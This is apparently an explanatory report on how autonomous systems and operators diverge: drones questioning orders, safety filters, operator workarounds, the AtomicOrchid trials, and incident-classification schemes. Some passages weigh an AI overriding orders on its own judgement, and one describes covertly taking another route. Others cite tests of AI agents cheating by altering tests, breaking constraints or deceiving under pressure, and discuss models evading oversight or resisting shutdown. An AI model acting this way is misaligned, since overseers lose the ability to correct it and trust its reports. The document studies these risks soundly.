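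A better test is to rerun the planning software without the new current measurement. If the simulated aircraft stay in their strips, the measurement probably caused the change. If they still go south, a misreading becomes more likely. But planning software can give different answers to identical inputs. In another of the paper's scenarios, two military staffs use the same system on the same problem and get different plans. The operator would therefore need several runs with the measurement and several without it. The comparison would identify only the cause, so the operator would still have to decide whether going south serves the goal.

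An action can fit both of the possibilities that the title suggests are alternatives. The paper treats reordering priorities as part of control, which a commander may or may not have delegated. If nobody delegated it, a system that correctly reorders its priorities in response to new intelligence has shown good judgement but also exceeded its authority. Mission command allows subordinates this kind of initiative only within limits the commander has set. The scenario shows that the two causes can look identical, but not how often either occurs. Richard and colleagues report that testers still have no standard way to separate acceptable adaptation from drift towards a different goal.

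### When refusing an order is justified

A system can also act against an order for good reasons. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, give the example of a person who orders a drone back to the command post without the drone's information that the flight would expose it to hostile fire. The team's goal is to remain safe, so they would want the drone to suggest a better alternative if it could find one.

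Whether this refusal is a violation depends on what the operator intends. An operator who doesn't know about the hostile fire presumably wants the drone to return safely, so flying straight home would obey the order but defeat its purpose. But the operator may know about the danger and want the drone back anyway, perhaps because it carries pictures that could save a patrol. Refusing would then be a violation. The order is the same in both cases, so the drone cannot tell from it which case applies.

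The drone therefore has a good reason to delay and ask, but a much weaker one to make the final decision. It could wait somewhere safe and send a message: "Hostile fire on the route. Return now, or wait?" Waiting preserves both options, whereas flying through the fire might destroy the drone. If waiting is just as dangerous, or the radio fails, the drone needs a default that someone with authority chose before the flight.

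Van Diggelen and colleagues give two other reasons why a drone might not carry out the order immediately. Its battery may be too low, in which case it should report the problem instead of trying and failing. It may also have an earlier order to photograph something, and if it is unclear which to do first, it should ask. Only the hostile-fire case involves a disagreement with the operator, because there the drone sets its own assessment of the team's goal against a clear order that it could carry out.

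They call commands that allow these responses "soft directives". An operator and a drone can also make firmer work agreements, which require the drone to do something or forbid it from doing something, such as flying over a village. An operator could use such an agreement to specify beforehand which orders the drone may question. The researchers admit that defining exactly what a soft directive means is still a challenge.

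### Commands as requests

A newer proposal, *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to every movement command. It treats an operator's words, gestures and button presses as requests that a drone must check before it moves. People sometimes give dangerous commands because they cannot see well, are distracted or have lost track of where the drone is, and software can misread a gesture.

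The drone's software first estimates how likely it is to have interpreted the request correctly. If that likelihood is high enough, it predicts the drone's path and checks the distance to the ground, obstacles and other drones. It also limits each movement, for example to one metre sideways or half a metre up or down. If the path is unsafe, the software shortens it step by step until it is safe, or rejects the request if no safe version exists. For example, if an operator asks the drone to move one metre towards a wall 1.2 metres away, and it must stay half a metre from obstacles, it would move 0.7 metres and stop. The software keeps checking during the movement and can interrupt it.

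The prototype handled voice, gesture and button commands in a laboratory, with a simple simulated drone. When the researchers placed obstacles in the drone's way, the prototype stopped or limited its movement. The tests did not include wind, errors in satellite positioning or radio delays. They show that such a filter can work in simple conditions, but they do not measure whether operators get more of what they want.

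This filter is much narrower than the judgement the hostile-fire example requires. It checks whether a movement is safe, not whether it serves the operator's wider aims. Its refusals are easier to predict because an operator can learn the minimum distance from a wall but would struggle to learn a drone's model of the mission's purpose.

The argument for treating commands as requests is that the asset often has better local information than the operator. But the operator may also have information the asset lacks, must be able to rely on commands when planning for several assets, and has to answer for the result. The most important reason for obedience is that operators need to correct an asset when it has misunderstood them. If the asset is allowed to overrule a correction because of what it thinks they want, the original misunderstanding can lead it to reject the correction.

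Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its own AI models. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the code's overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control, and that models must not try to evade oversight. The draft also bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

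Microsoft has not yet used the draft to train models. It plans to publish a revised version around the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet know how well its models will follow it. Keeping people in control could mean that the search aircraft leave a task unfinished instead of working around a limit. C would then turn back at the boundary and report an unfinished strip, even if the missing boat was probably inside.

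An autonomous system can refuse some orders and still leave people in control. If a drone waits outside the hostile fire and reports that it has not returned, it has failed its task openly, and the operator can still decide what happens next. The operator cannot make that decision if the drone reports "returning" while secretly taking another route. Refusals are therefore better judged by whether the system is open about them than by whether it obeys the exact words of the order.

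A system should obey a command to stop with as little resistance as possible, but it can reasonably check a command that creates a new danger. Nelson's voice software looks for "stop" before it looks for directions such as "go left". A winged aircraft would fall if it stopped in the air, so its "stop" command would need to mean something like "circle here and do nothing else".

An asset also has to announce when it refuses a command. If B does not respond, its radio may have failed, its software may have put it in a holding pattern after detecting a fault, or it may have received the command and rejected it. The operator needs to act differently in each case but can't tell them apart from the lack of response. Nelson and colleagues' prototype discards speech that matches no known phrase. An operator who wasn't told this had happened could easily mistake a speech recognition failure for disobedience.

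### When several people's intentions apply

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars waited when they could have proceeded. A driverless taxi would make the opposite error if it entered a closed stretch of road and tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic.

The passenger wants to reach a destination, the taxi company presumably wants its cars to obey road closures, and the police have the authority to stop traffic. When the car enters the closure, it goes against the intent of both the company and the police, although it may be following the route the passenger requested.

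The kind of violation depends on what the car's software detected. If it missed the signs, it had no stop instruction to disobey. It may have treated the police cars as ordinary stopped vehicles, which drivers are often right to pass. If it recognised a police roadblock and went round it anyway, that would be a more serious violation and would need a different repair. The company would have to examine the car's records to find out which happened.

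Crash statistics would not reveal how often such violations happen, because a car can drive through a closure without hurting anyone.

### Software agents that cheat

Researchers can look for violations by software agents in controlled tests. Richard and colleagues cite 2026 tests in which many of the most advanced AI models broke their constraints or took a series of deceptive steps when testers put them under pressure. Newer models were not reliably safer than older ones. In other tests they cite, agents drifted from their assigned goals under pressure, during long deliberation or when they had a lot of text to keep track of.

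Cheating on a task is usually a violation, because someone who sets a task normally wants an honest result. An agent asked to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. This would satisfy the wording of the request but defeat its purpose. If the user had forbidden changes to the tests, it would also break an explicit instruction. A single cheating rate does not distinguish between these two violations. Nor does it distinguish an agent that misunderstood the task from one that recognised the user's intent and acted against it.

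Tests that deliberately apply pressure also don't measure how often agents commit violations in everyday work, which may offer fewer or different opportunities to cheat. To estimate the risk for their own tasks, users would need to test the agent on similar work, with the intended result and the forbidden methods written down beforehand. Even a low rate can matter when agents do a lot of work. An agent that cheated in 1% of runs would cheat about 100 times in 10,000 runs.

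## Workarounds: how operators get results the controls do not offer

When an asset's controls will not produce the result an operator wants, the operator often improvises another way to get it, called a workaround. In the sea search, the shore station has no command to mark the yacht as ruled out, so the operator draws a small no-fly circle around it, as if a crane stood there, and Aircraft A keeps away.

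A workaround is deliberate, unlike an error such as drawing the circle around the wrong boat. It doesn't necessarily break a rule, since the operator may be fully entitled to draw no-fly circles. But an operator who enters a false boundary so that C can fly into the closed area has both bypassed the software and exceeded their own authority.

Skilled use is harder to tell apart from a workaround. An experienced operator who sends B out against the wind, so that it flies home with the wind behind it, is using the route command well and for its intended purpose. The circle around the yacht uses a command for a purpose its designers did not intend, and it gives the software false information. If an instructor later teaches the trick to every new operator, it is no longer improvised, but the shore station still lacks a control that does the same thing.

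### Adapting the system or adapting the task

Koopman and Hoffman (2003), in *Work-arounds, make-work, and kludges*, wrote that researchers on intelligent systems had not yet clearly defined any of the three terms in the title. In ordinary usage, a kludge is a clumsy fix that works, and make-work is effort that a system demands but does little for the user's goal. The circle around the yacht is a kludge, and redrawing it every few minutes as the yacht moves is make-work. Koopman and Hoffman wanted researchers to study all three as a normal part of how people use computers, rather than as an embarrassment.

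Cook and Woods (1996) watched skilled medical staff start using a new, highly integrated computer system. Their paper, *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, describes two ways the staff adapted. In system tailoring, as Woods, Dekker and colleagues define it, people adapt the device and its surroundings to keep their existing ways of working. In task tailoring, they change their ways of working to suit the device.

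Heart-surgery teams adapted in two ways when their hospital introduced a computerised patient monitor. They set it up so that they would rarely have to touch it at critical moments, although this gave up much of the flexibility that was meant to be its advantage. They also learned to use quiet periods for the tasks it required. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, an early account of computerised equipment in such operating rooms, suggests that such adaptations can reveal working patterns that designers would otherwise miss.

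At the shore station, taping a paper list of ruled-out boats beside the screen would be system tailoring, and checking the list before every descent would be task tailoring. The operator tapes up the list once, when work is quiet, but has to check it every time, including when they are busiest and most likely to forget.

### Five ways round a missing control

Operators can give a system false or indirect inputs. They work out which input a decision depends on and change it, and the software responds correctly to false information. In insurance call centres, some software would not quote a price until staff had filled in certain fields, so they typed in dummy data, which got them the price but made the company's customer records worse. The participant who tricked the planner in the MIT experiment on goal weights did something similar.

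This is dangerous because other people and programs use the same input. To make B leave a patch of water, the search operator could mark the patch as searched. B would leave, but the map would wrongly show the patch as searched, and whoever took over the next shift would have no reason to doubt it.

Another way is to split a task into commands that the system accepts. Suppose B runs the older software, which can circle a fixed point but cannot follow a drifting object. The operator wants it to stay with a piece of wreckage that drifts at one metre per second, and B's camera covers everything within 150 metres of the point it circles. If the operator centres the circle on the wreckage, the wreckage drifts out of view after two and a half minutes, and the operator has to send a new point. If each new point takes 15 seconds to send, this takes six minutes of every hour. Placing each point 150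 metres ahead of the wreckage doubles the interval and halves the work. Operators also split tasks when a play does not fit and they have to replace it with detailed orders.

Operators can also take manual control. People who supervise automation often respond to pressure by going back from complicated modes to simpler ones, or by taking over the whole task themselves. During the San Francisco blackout, people retrieved stalled Waymo cars by hand. The test pilot's decision to send an uncrewed jet to a safe heading is a less clear example of a workaround, because the team had planned that heading in advance as a fallback, which makes it one of the intended controls.

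Some operators avoid a function altogether. In the first three months with the new heart-surgery monitor, physicians used only some of the options in its menus. Leaving an option unused could be a workaround, if the option gets in the way, or a missed opportunity, if it would have helped.

The remaining way is to bring in tools or people from outside the system, and US drone crews did this on a large scale.

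### Drone crews who changed their own job

When the US Air Force flew early Predator drones over Bosnia in the 1990s, the crews could barely communicate with anyone. The pilot programmed the autopilot to fly from target to target, while two sensor operators found and tracked whatever was on the list. The experimental control station was not allowed to send or receive classified information. Apart from the pictures, all communication went through a planning cell in a tent outside, by telephone or through the tent flaps.

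For his thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, Cullen (2011), an Air Force fighter pilot, studied how this changed by interviewing 97 pilots, sensor operators, intelligence coordinators and image analysts in 2009 and 2010 and watching training missions. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Predatory networks*, a detailed summary of the thesis, crews rearranged the control station and their tasks. With their commanders, they built up direct voice and secure chat contact with the people who used their pictures, including ground troops, image analysts and military lawyers. Commanders visited Afghanistan and Iraq to get to know the troops the drones supported. By 2003 the Air Force was flying missions from Nevada with aircraft based overseas, and a single intelligence coordinator inside the control station had replaced the tent.

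Talking to the soldiers on the ground let crews find out why the soldiers wanted a picture, and look somewhere else if that would serve them better. Crews could not have learned the reason from a list of targets, which only specifies what to photograph, or from better flight controls.

The crews had other motives too. Cullen writes that they were moving from the low-status work of gathering and passing on data to higher-status work that contributed to commanders' decisions. One Reaper squadron renamed its jobs using fighter crews' terms. Users who rebuild a system may therefore be changing its purpose as well as fixing its faults.

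Mindell (2015), in *War Robots Don't Have Minds of Their Own*, agrees that users, including commanders and troops, led much of the Predator's evolution. But Mindell supervised Cullen's thesis, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. Mindell stresses that the Predator does not make decisions on its own. The crews were therefore working around poor communications and a poor control station, and their experience is only indirect evidence about assets that choose their own actions.

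### Negotiating with a planning agent

AtomicOrchid tests that situation more directly, because in this game a program gives people orders. Players with phones hurry around a 400-by-400-metre area of a university campus to rescue virtual targets from a spreading virtual cloud of radioactive gas. Each target needs two people with particular roles, such as a soldier and a transporter for fuel, so players have to keep changing partners. A headquarters can see the whole cloud, but each player sees only the radiation reading at their own location. The planning program pairs players and assigns them targets to rescue as many targets as possible with as little travel as possible.

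*Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams* (Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in which the program sent instructions directly to the players. Sixteen people, mostly students, took part in two half-hour sessions. Players could accept or reject each instruction. Headquarters could watch and send text messages but could not edit the plan, an arrangement the researchers call "on the loop".

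Players followed 30 of the 51 instructions. They followed 21 of the 23 that let an existing pair stay together for its next target, 5 of the 10 that split a pair after it had finished a task, and only 4 of the 18 that interrupted a task already under way.

The researchers attribute the drop to a hidden social pressure, because people find it awkward to leave a partner and are reluctant to leave something half done. Distance may explain more of it. Players followed only one of the 17 instructions to join someone far away. If existing pairs were always close together, 11 of the instructions that interrupted a task or changed a pair didn't send anyone far, and players followed 8 of those. People seem fairly willing to change partners when they can see the new one.

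The program could also change its instructions faster than people could carry them out. In two minutes, one player received five instructions naming four different partners. The player's partner at the time asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?" Players could only give the program that information through the reject button, so they pressed it. Some expected it to restore the previous assignment, and others expected a new partner for the same target. Instead, it kept the rejected target from that player for a minute and triggered a new plan for everyone. Six of the 25 new plans came from rejections, and the players who pressed the button did not seem to know that they were disrupting other pairs. Another pair agreed to ignore the program after it interrupted them.

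The headquarters also worked around the program by assigning tasks through text messages, which it mostly used for warnings and safe routes. It sent 16 messages about tasks and partners, some of which contradicted the program, and players carried out only 5. In one case, headquarters told a pair that a target was unreachable, and four seconds later the program sent one of them back to the same target with someone else.

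In the next version, called "in-the-loop", the researchers replaced this workaround with proper controls for the headquarters. *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) compares the two versions. In the new one, the headquarters decided when to ask for a plan, could edit it by dragging players and targets, and had to approve it before any player saw it. It could also tick a "keep" box to protect a task from the next plan. A player's rejection now went to the headquarters as a request instead of automatically triggering a new plan.

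| | On the loop | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the program created | 51 | 45 |
| Changed or dropped by headquarters before sending | No control for this | 11 |
| Added by headquarters | No control for this | 5 |
| Sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Rejected | 11 | 1 |
| No response from one or both players | 16 | 8 |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (72%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

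Acceptance and completion both rose sharply, partly because the rates count only the instructions that the headquarters let through. Measured against all 50 instructions that the program or the headquarters created, the completion rate was 56%, still higher than before. But the share of targets rescued hardly changed, so there is no clear sign that the new version made the teams better at the game.

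Fischer and colleagues warn that the players and the phone display also differed between the trials, so the headquarters' new role may not explain the whole improvement. Their significance tests also treat each instruction as independent, although the same few people received many of them.

The headquarters' new power worked well in one incident and badly in another. In the first, a pair was already heading for its target, but at least one of them had not pressed "accept", so the program treated them as free and proposed another task. The headquarters noticed, ticked "keep", asked for a new plan and approved it, all within 24 seconds and without the pair knowing. In the second, the headquarters called the program's opening plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the cloud. Two players "died" and only one of the three replacement tasks succeeded. Fischer and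 colleagues suggest that the program should comment on a human's changes or simulate their likely outcome, which would have warned the headquarters while leaving it in control.

The headquarters also seems to have approved some plans without much thought, which led to unnecessary changes of partner. Anthropic found a similar habit among Claude Code users, who approve nearly everything. Today's language-model agents remove one obstacle these players faced, because a person can tell an agent "we are already on our way" in ordinary words, but the agent may still not change the plan correctly.

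### Resilience or hidden repair work

A workaround can show resilience, with people adapting so that the task succeeds in conditions the designers did not foresee. It can also be hidden labour that makes a faulty design look sound. The "keep" incident was both, because the headquarters saved the pair's task but had to do so only because the program relied on a button that people hurrying across a campus often forgot to press. A better program would also have used information about where they were going.

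The case for resilience is strongest when the problem is new or rare. No designer can provide a command for every situation, and an operator limited to approved methods would be helpless when no command fits. Suppose a waterspout crosses the search area one afternoon and the operator draws a false no-fly circle around it. That isn't clearly a reason to add a waterspout command to the shore station.

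A design fault is more likely when different operators repeatedly improvise the same fix. An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 after its crew apparently entered "33", meaning a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, while the automation was in a mode that treated it as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. British Airways had already had an incident involving the same confusion. Its training captains had developed their own lessons to prevent it, and the airline's head of safety learned of these only later. The lessons may well have protected British Airways' passengers, but they didn't help other airlines, and they made the problem look like a matter of training when the display and the modes also needed attention.

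Operators answer for the result, so they work hard to make bad equipment perform, and the better they succeed, the less reason a designer has to change it. This becomes a problem when the workaround fails. It may depend on one person who knows the trick or on a quiet moment to perform it, and a software update can change what it does. For example, if an update shared the shore station's no-fly circles with the helicopter crew, the imaginary crane around the yacht would appear as an obstacle on the crew's map, and they might fly a longer route to avoid it.

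A control station is not necessarily good just because skilled people have achieved a lot with it. The drone crews that Cullen studied turned an isolated station into a useful part of a much larger operation. Yet Mica Endsley, then the US Air Force's outgoing chief scientist, described the Predator and Reaper stations as "kluged together" to meet an urgent need, with displays that were hard to read and badly placed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RPA Cockpit, Mental Overhaul*, Endsley gave this as one reason why these aircraft had six times as many accidents as crewed ones. Other differences between the aircraft may account for much of that gap.

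### What logs and interviews can reveal

Investigators can find workarounds in a log more easily if they look for patterns. Several operators may use the same odd sequence of commands, take manual control at the same point in a task, or never touch a function that the designers thought essential. A no-fly circle that moves at the speed of a yacht is another strong clue. Investigators can then use the log to check how often each pattern occurs, how long it takes and whether it becomes less reliable when the operator is busy.

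A log can't show what the operator was trying to do, and it may not even show what people did. In the on-the-loop trial, players accepted 24 instructions but followed 30. Counting only button presses would have underestimated how far people cooperated with the program. The researchers could see the difference because camera operators had followed the teams around the campus.

Interviews can reveal the purpose, but they also have weaknesses. The headquarters staff in that trial said they felt they were supporting the program rather than taking control, yet 5 of their 11 direct orders overrode it. British Airways' A320 pilots were reluctant to admit that the design might have a shortcoming. People may also not mention a workaround if they expect to be punished for it, or if they have used it so long that they consider it the normal method.

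An interviewer therefore learns more by replaying a particular moment from the log than by asking whether the system works well. For the circle around the yacht, the interviewer could ask what the operator wanted A to do, which command they tried first, how they learned the trick, and what they would do if it stopped working. If the operator tried the proper controls and found no suitable command, the design is probably at fault. If a suitable command existed but the operator didn't know about it, training or a clearer menu might be enough. If the operator knew the command but distrusted it, the investigator can test the command.

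The interviewer should ask about workarounds that succeeded as well as those that failed, and reviewers should judge each one without knowing its outcome. Anaesthetists have rated the same care as worse when they knew the patient had fared badly, and reviewers of workarounds are likely to make the same mistake.

The most direct test is to add the missing control. If designers add an "ignore this object" button and operators stop drawing circles around yachts, they were almost certainly drawing them because they had no such button. If operators keep drawing circles, they may find the button slower, may not trust it, or may be using circles for a purpose nobody has asked them about yet. The designers should introduce the button at some shore stations before others, without changing anything else at the same time, which would avoid the main uncertainty in the AtomicOrchid comparison.

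## Ways of classifying the gaps

People classify these gaps for at least three purposes. Designers want to find faults before anyone uses the system, investigators want to code incidents so they can count and compare them, and employers or courts want to decide who is responsible.

A classification scheme that suits one purpose may be poor for another. A designer uses categories to prompt ideas, so they can overlap and include events that never happen. An investigator who counts incidents needs categories that a colleague would apply in the same way, or the totals mean little. Assigning responsibility depends on what each person knew and could have done, which a count of incidents does not include.

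One incident from the sea search can be used to compare the main schemes. Nobody searches the open water that C left, because B's software waits for an assignment while the operator believes B will move over by itself. This incident is correctly classed as a missed opportunity in the eight-case table, but the cause isn't part of that label.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation. Use means voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects people's performance, and leave operators with whatever work remains.

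Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often arise because designers ignore how rare the event is. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 floating objects come from the missing boat. A's software flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags about 50 (5%) of the other 990. Only 9 of its 59 alarms, or about 15%, are real. An operator therefore has a reason to start ignoring the alarms, even though the software's error rates look low.

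The unsearched water could belong in three of the four categories. The operator relied on B to do something it would not do, which is misuse. If the operator knew that B needed an order but habitually left it idle, that would be disuse. If B's designers made it wait without considering whether a busy operator would notice, that is abuse, which can promote misuse and disuse. An investigator has to know what the operator believed before choosing a category.

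All four categories describe what people do. If the operator had sent B promptly and a software fault had kept it circling, the same water would have gone unsearched, but nobody would have misused or neglected anything.

### Four kinds of unsafe control action

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method engineers use to work out how a system could cause losses. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are orders or actions that would lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions. Finally, they work out why these might occur and why a correct order might not have its intended effect.

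The handbook's main example is an automatic brake on an airliner. The last column applies the same four kinds to searching the water that C left.

| Kind | Automatic brake | Searching the water |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The brake does nothing after landing. | Nobody sends B. |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The brake comes on during a normal take-off. | The operator sends B when it has only enough battery to get home. |
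| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brake comes on too long after touchdown. | The operator sends B too late for it to finish. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brake releases before the aircraft has slowed down. | B leaves with half the water unsearched. |

The two rows about timing cover cases that the eight-case table handles badly. If B searches the water an hour late, the entry in the "done" column has to be "yes", even though the crew may have died because of the delay.

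Leveson and Thomas describe the four kinds as "provably complete". This is right in a narrow sense, because a controller either gives an order or does not, and an order can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the analyst supplies the list of orders. An analyst who never thought of B taking over another aircraft's water would not consider what happens when B fails to do so.

STPA treats people and machines in the same way, so the incident produces two entries: the operator does not order B to search the water, and B's planner does not choose a track into it, in both cases while no other aircraft is covering the water and B can still reach it. The first is caused by the operator's wrong "process model", meaning a false belief about the state of the system, and the second by a flawed rule in B's planner. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers share a process,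 each may make wrong assumptions about what the other will do, as happened here.

Analysts can reverse each entry to get a requirement. For example, B must move into unsearched water that it can reach, or the operator must send it there before its battery runs too low. A designer can choose between these two options before building anything.

The list of hazards determines whether the analysis includes the unsearched water. Leveson and Thomas allow hazards to include the loss of a mission, but an analyst who lists only collisions and injuries to other people will find nothing wrong with an idle aircraft. They advise anyone who finds an important unsafe action that matches no listed hazard to check whether the list is incomplete.

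STPA takes account of what people want mainly through the losses they choose to avoid at the start of the analysis. It therefore classifies C's successful trespass differently from the eight-case table, which treats it as unauthorised but welcome. In STPA, flying into the closed area is unsafe even when C finds the boat, because in the worst case the helicopter would have been in C's path. This classification is more useful to a designer, who has to decide what C should do on every flight, but it would be an odd way to count what went wrong on this one.

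*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which extends STPA to advanced AI models, notes that analysts can also apply the method to systems already in service. There it can identify factors that might contribute to a loss. It does not estimate how often the loss will occur, because it analyzes worst cases and deliberately leaves out likelihood.

### Failures where people and machines meet

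Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, concentrate on the points where people and machines exchange information. "Left shifting" means doing this analysis earlier in design. Analysts draw each side's work as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and mark every arrow that crosses from one loop to the other. They apply a general list of failures to each arrow, adapting it to the system, and then trace each failure's causes and effects.

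One set of questions compares the way a person uses the system's output with the way the designer meant them to use it. Another set covers the output itself:

- accuracy, or how often the output is acceptable
- bias, or whether the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern
- variability, or whether the same input keeps producing the same output
- stability, or how much a small change in the input alters the output
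- uncertainty, or how the system handles and reports degrees of confidence
- robustness, or whether performance falls gradually near the limits of what the system was built for

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented air traffic control system, in which an AI program recommends where in the landing order to fit an aircraft that has declared a fuel emergency. A real event in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land it earlier.

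One possible failure is that the controller cannot understand the recommendation in time. The analyst might trace this back to unusual data, or to a recommended order that kept changing in response to tiny changes in the input. The analyst might also trace it forward to the controller ignoring the program, which is disuse, or following its advice without understanding it, which is misuse. Training controllers to trust the program would reduce disuse but make misuse worse, so fixing the recommendation is safer.

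Suppose B sends the status "holding" when it finishes its strip of the search. B's designers meant this as a request for work, but the operator thinks B is about to move. An analyst could find this problem by checking whether a busy operator would understand the message in time. But if B sends nothing when it finishes, the diagram has no arrow to which the analyst can apply the questions. Johnson's interdependence analysis is more likely to reveal a missing message, because it starts from what each step of the task requires.

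Larwood and colleagues take the terms use, misuse, disuse and abuse from Parasuraman and Riley but change their meanings. They link misuse to uses the designer did not intend, whereas Parasuraman and Riley define it as relying on automation too much. For example, an operator who draws a false no-fly circle around a yacht is using the map in an unintended way without relying on it too much. Abuse also seems to become something that a user does, when it was originally the fault of designers and managers. Two incident databases with a "misuse" column may therefore record different things.

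The method is a proposal with a worked example, and only a trial on a real project could show whether it finds faults that other analyses miss.

### Gaps in control

*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) focuses more on responsibility. (Simeon Calvert is a transport researcher, not the Calvert who built the humanoid-robot system.) The paper applies a philosophical account of meaningful human control, which sets two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system, meaning the car and driver together, has to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, such as intentions and plans. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or operation has to understand what it can do and recognise that they may have to answer for what it does.

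They examined three crashes in the United States: the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and another 2018 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked police car. The Uber car detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision, and its software determined that the car needed to brake 1.3 seconds before the collision. But emergency braking was switched off, and the car had no way to alert the driver to brake. The driver was distracted and braked less than a second before the collision.

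If control means only who performs which task, these cars had no gap. The software steered and managed the speed, the driver was supposed to monitor, and control could pass to the driver at any moment, whether or not the driver was ready. Calvert and colleagues see this handover as the problem, because people who only monitor automation react slowly, and assigning them to step in does not make them able to do it. The manufacturers knew their cars' limits, but many companies used disclaimers to shield themselves from responsibility. Calvert and colleagues conclude that none of the three cars was under meaningful human control.

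The unsearched water fits this pattern. The operator could have sent B at any moment, so every task had an owner. Tracking failed because the operator and the aircraft together did not act on the reason for searching that water. Tracing is doubtful because the operator did not understand that B would wait, and the designers who did understand may think sending B was the operator's job.

The scheme clearly covers inaction, because all three crashes involved a car that did not brake as it should have. It is much worse at distinguishing between incidents, because both conditions failed in every case, even though the causes ranged from an undetected trailer to a disabled brake. The finding on tracking is also somewhat uncertain. It is listed in one of the paper's tables as having failed with respect to the driver, but according to the text it may in some sense have succeeded.

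The relevant reasons also include more than the operator's intent. A driver in a hurry might want to ignore a stop sign, and Calvert and colleagues would hope the car stops anyway. Under the definitions used here, stopping would be a violation because it goes against what the operator wants. Deciding who is to blame requires the wider set of reasons, which includes other people's safety, while judging whether the car does what its driver means requires looking at the driver's intent alone.

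### The same incident in every scheme

| Scheme | Code for the unsearched water | Can it record inaction? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-case table | Missed opportunity | Yes | Causes, and whether an action came too late |
| Use, misuse, disuse and abuse | Misuse, disuse or abuse, depending on the reason | Only a person's | Faults in the machine's own behaviour |
| Unsafe control actions | "Not provided", once for the operator and once for B | Yes, if the hazards include unsearched water | How likely the loss is, and who is to blame |
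| Failures at points of contact | A status message the operator misunderstands | Only where analysts have drawn a point of contact | Messages that nobody thought to include |
| Gaps in control | Tracking failed and tracing is doubtful | Yes | The kind of error and its timing |

An investigator using any of the four published schemes can find the operator's false belief that B would move by itself. Depending on the scheme, the belief is classified as overreliance, a wrong process model, a misread message or a failure to understand what the system can do. The schemes differ more in how they classify B's waiting. In STPA it is an unsafe action by B itself, whereas in Parasuraman and Riley's scheme it can count only as a mistake by B's designers.

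### Grading interventions on a real road

In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) tried a classification on real data. In September 2025 they made 26 rides in an automated Volkswagen van that ran an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving program. The rides covered 236 km of city streets, country roads and highway, with a safety driver in the van and a remote operator on call. People had to take control unexpectedly 30 times, including five times remotely.

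Companies that test driverless cars in California report such interventions every year, but critics say the official definition is ambiguous and companies apply it inconsistently. A simple count also gives the same weight to a near-collision and an intervention by an overcautious driver. Seegert and colleagues therefore graded each event.

| Grade | Meaning | Nearest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident was highly probable without the intervention. | Violation |
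| Precautionary | The van misbehaved briefly but would probably have recovered. | Violation |
| Regulatory violation | The van was about to break a traffic rule, without immediate danger. | Violation |
| Operational deadlock | The van stopped safely and could not find a way to continue. | Missed opportunity |
| False positive | The van was driving safely and legally. | None by the van; the driver interrupted a wanted action |

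The written descriptions suggest that 6 of the 30 interventions were false positives, 8 were deadlocks and 3 were regulatory violations, which leaves 13 in the two more dangerous grades. Counting all 30 gives one intervention every 7.9 km. Leaving out the false positives gives one every 9.8 km, and counting only the 13 gives one every 18 km. The distance between interventions can therefore more than double for the same van on the same rides, depending on which grades someone counts.

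The grades also separate faults that need different repairs. In six of the deadlocks, the van stayed behind vehicles parked in its lane because its software could not tell them from vehicles waiting in a queue. Making it overtake more readily would solve this, but the van would then sometimes try to pass cars waiting at a traffic light.

Several grades depend on what would have happened if nobody had intervened. An expert annotator estimated this afterwards from the recordings, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are subjective. The safety driver had to decide without knowing what the van would do next. Five of the six false positives occurred as the van approached an object it had detected, and the researchers attribute them to a lack of trust. But on eight other occasions the van lost track of objects that were still there, in one case accelerating towards a bus. If these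 moments looked alike from the driver's seat, the driver's caution was justified in 8 cases out of 13, and intervening was a reasonable decision even when it was graded a false positive.

The data can include the van's inaction only if somebody ended it. The trial would have recorded no event if the van had waited a minute behind a delivery lorry and then moved off by itself, or if the driver had missed a good reason to intervene and nothing had happened as a result.

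### Unknown intent and several causes

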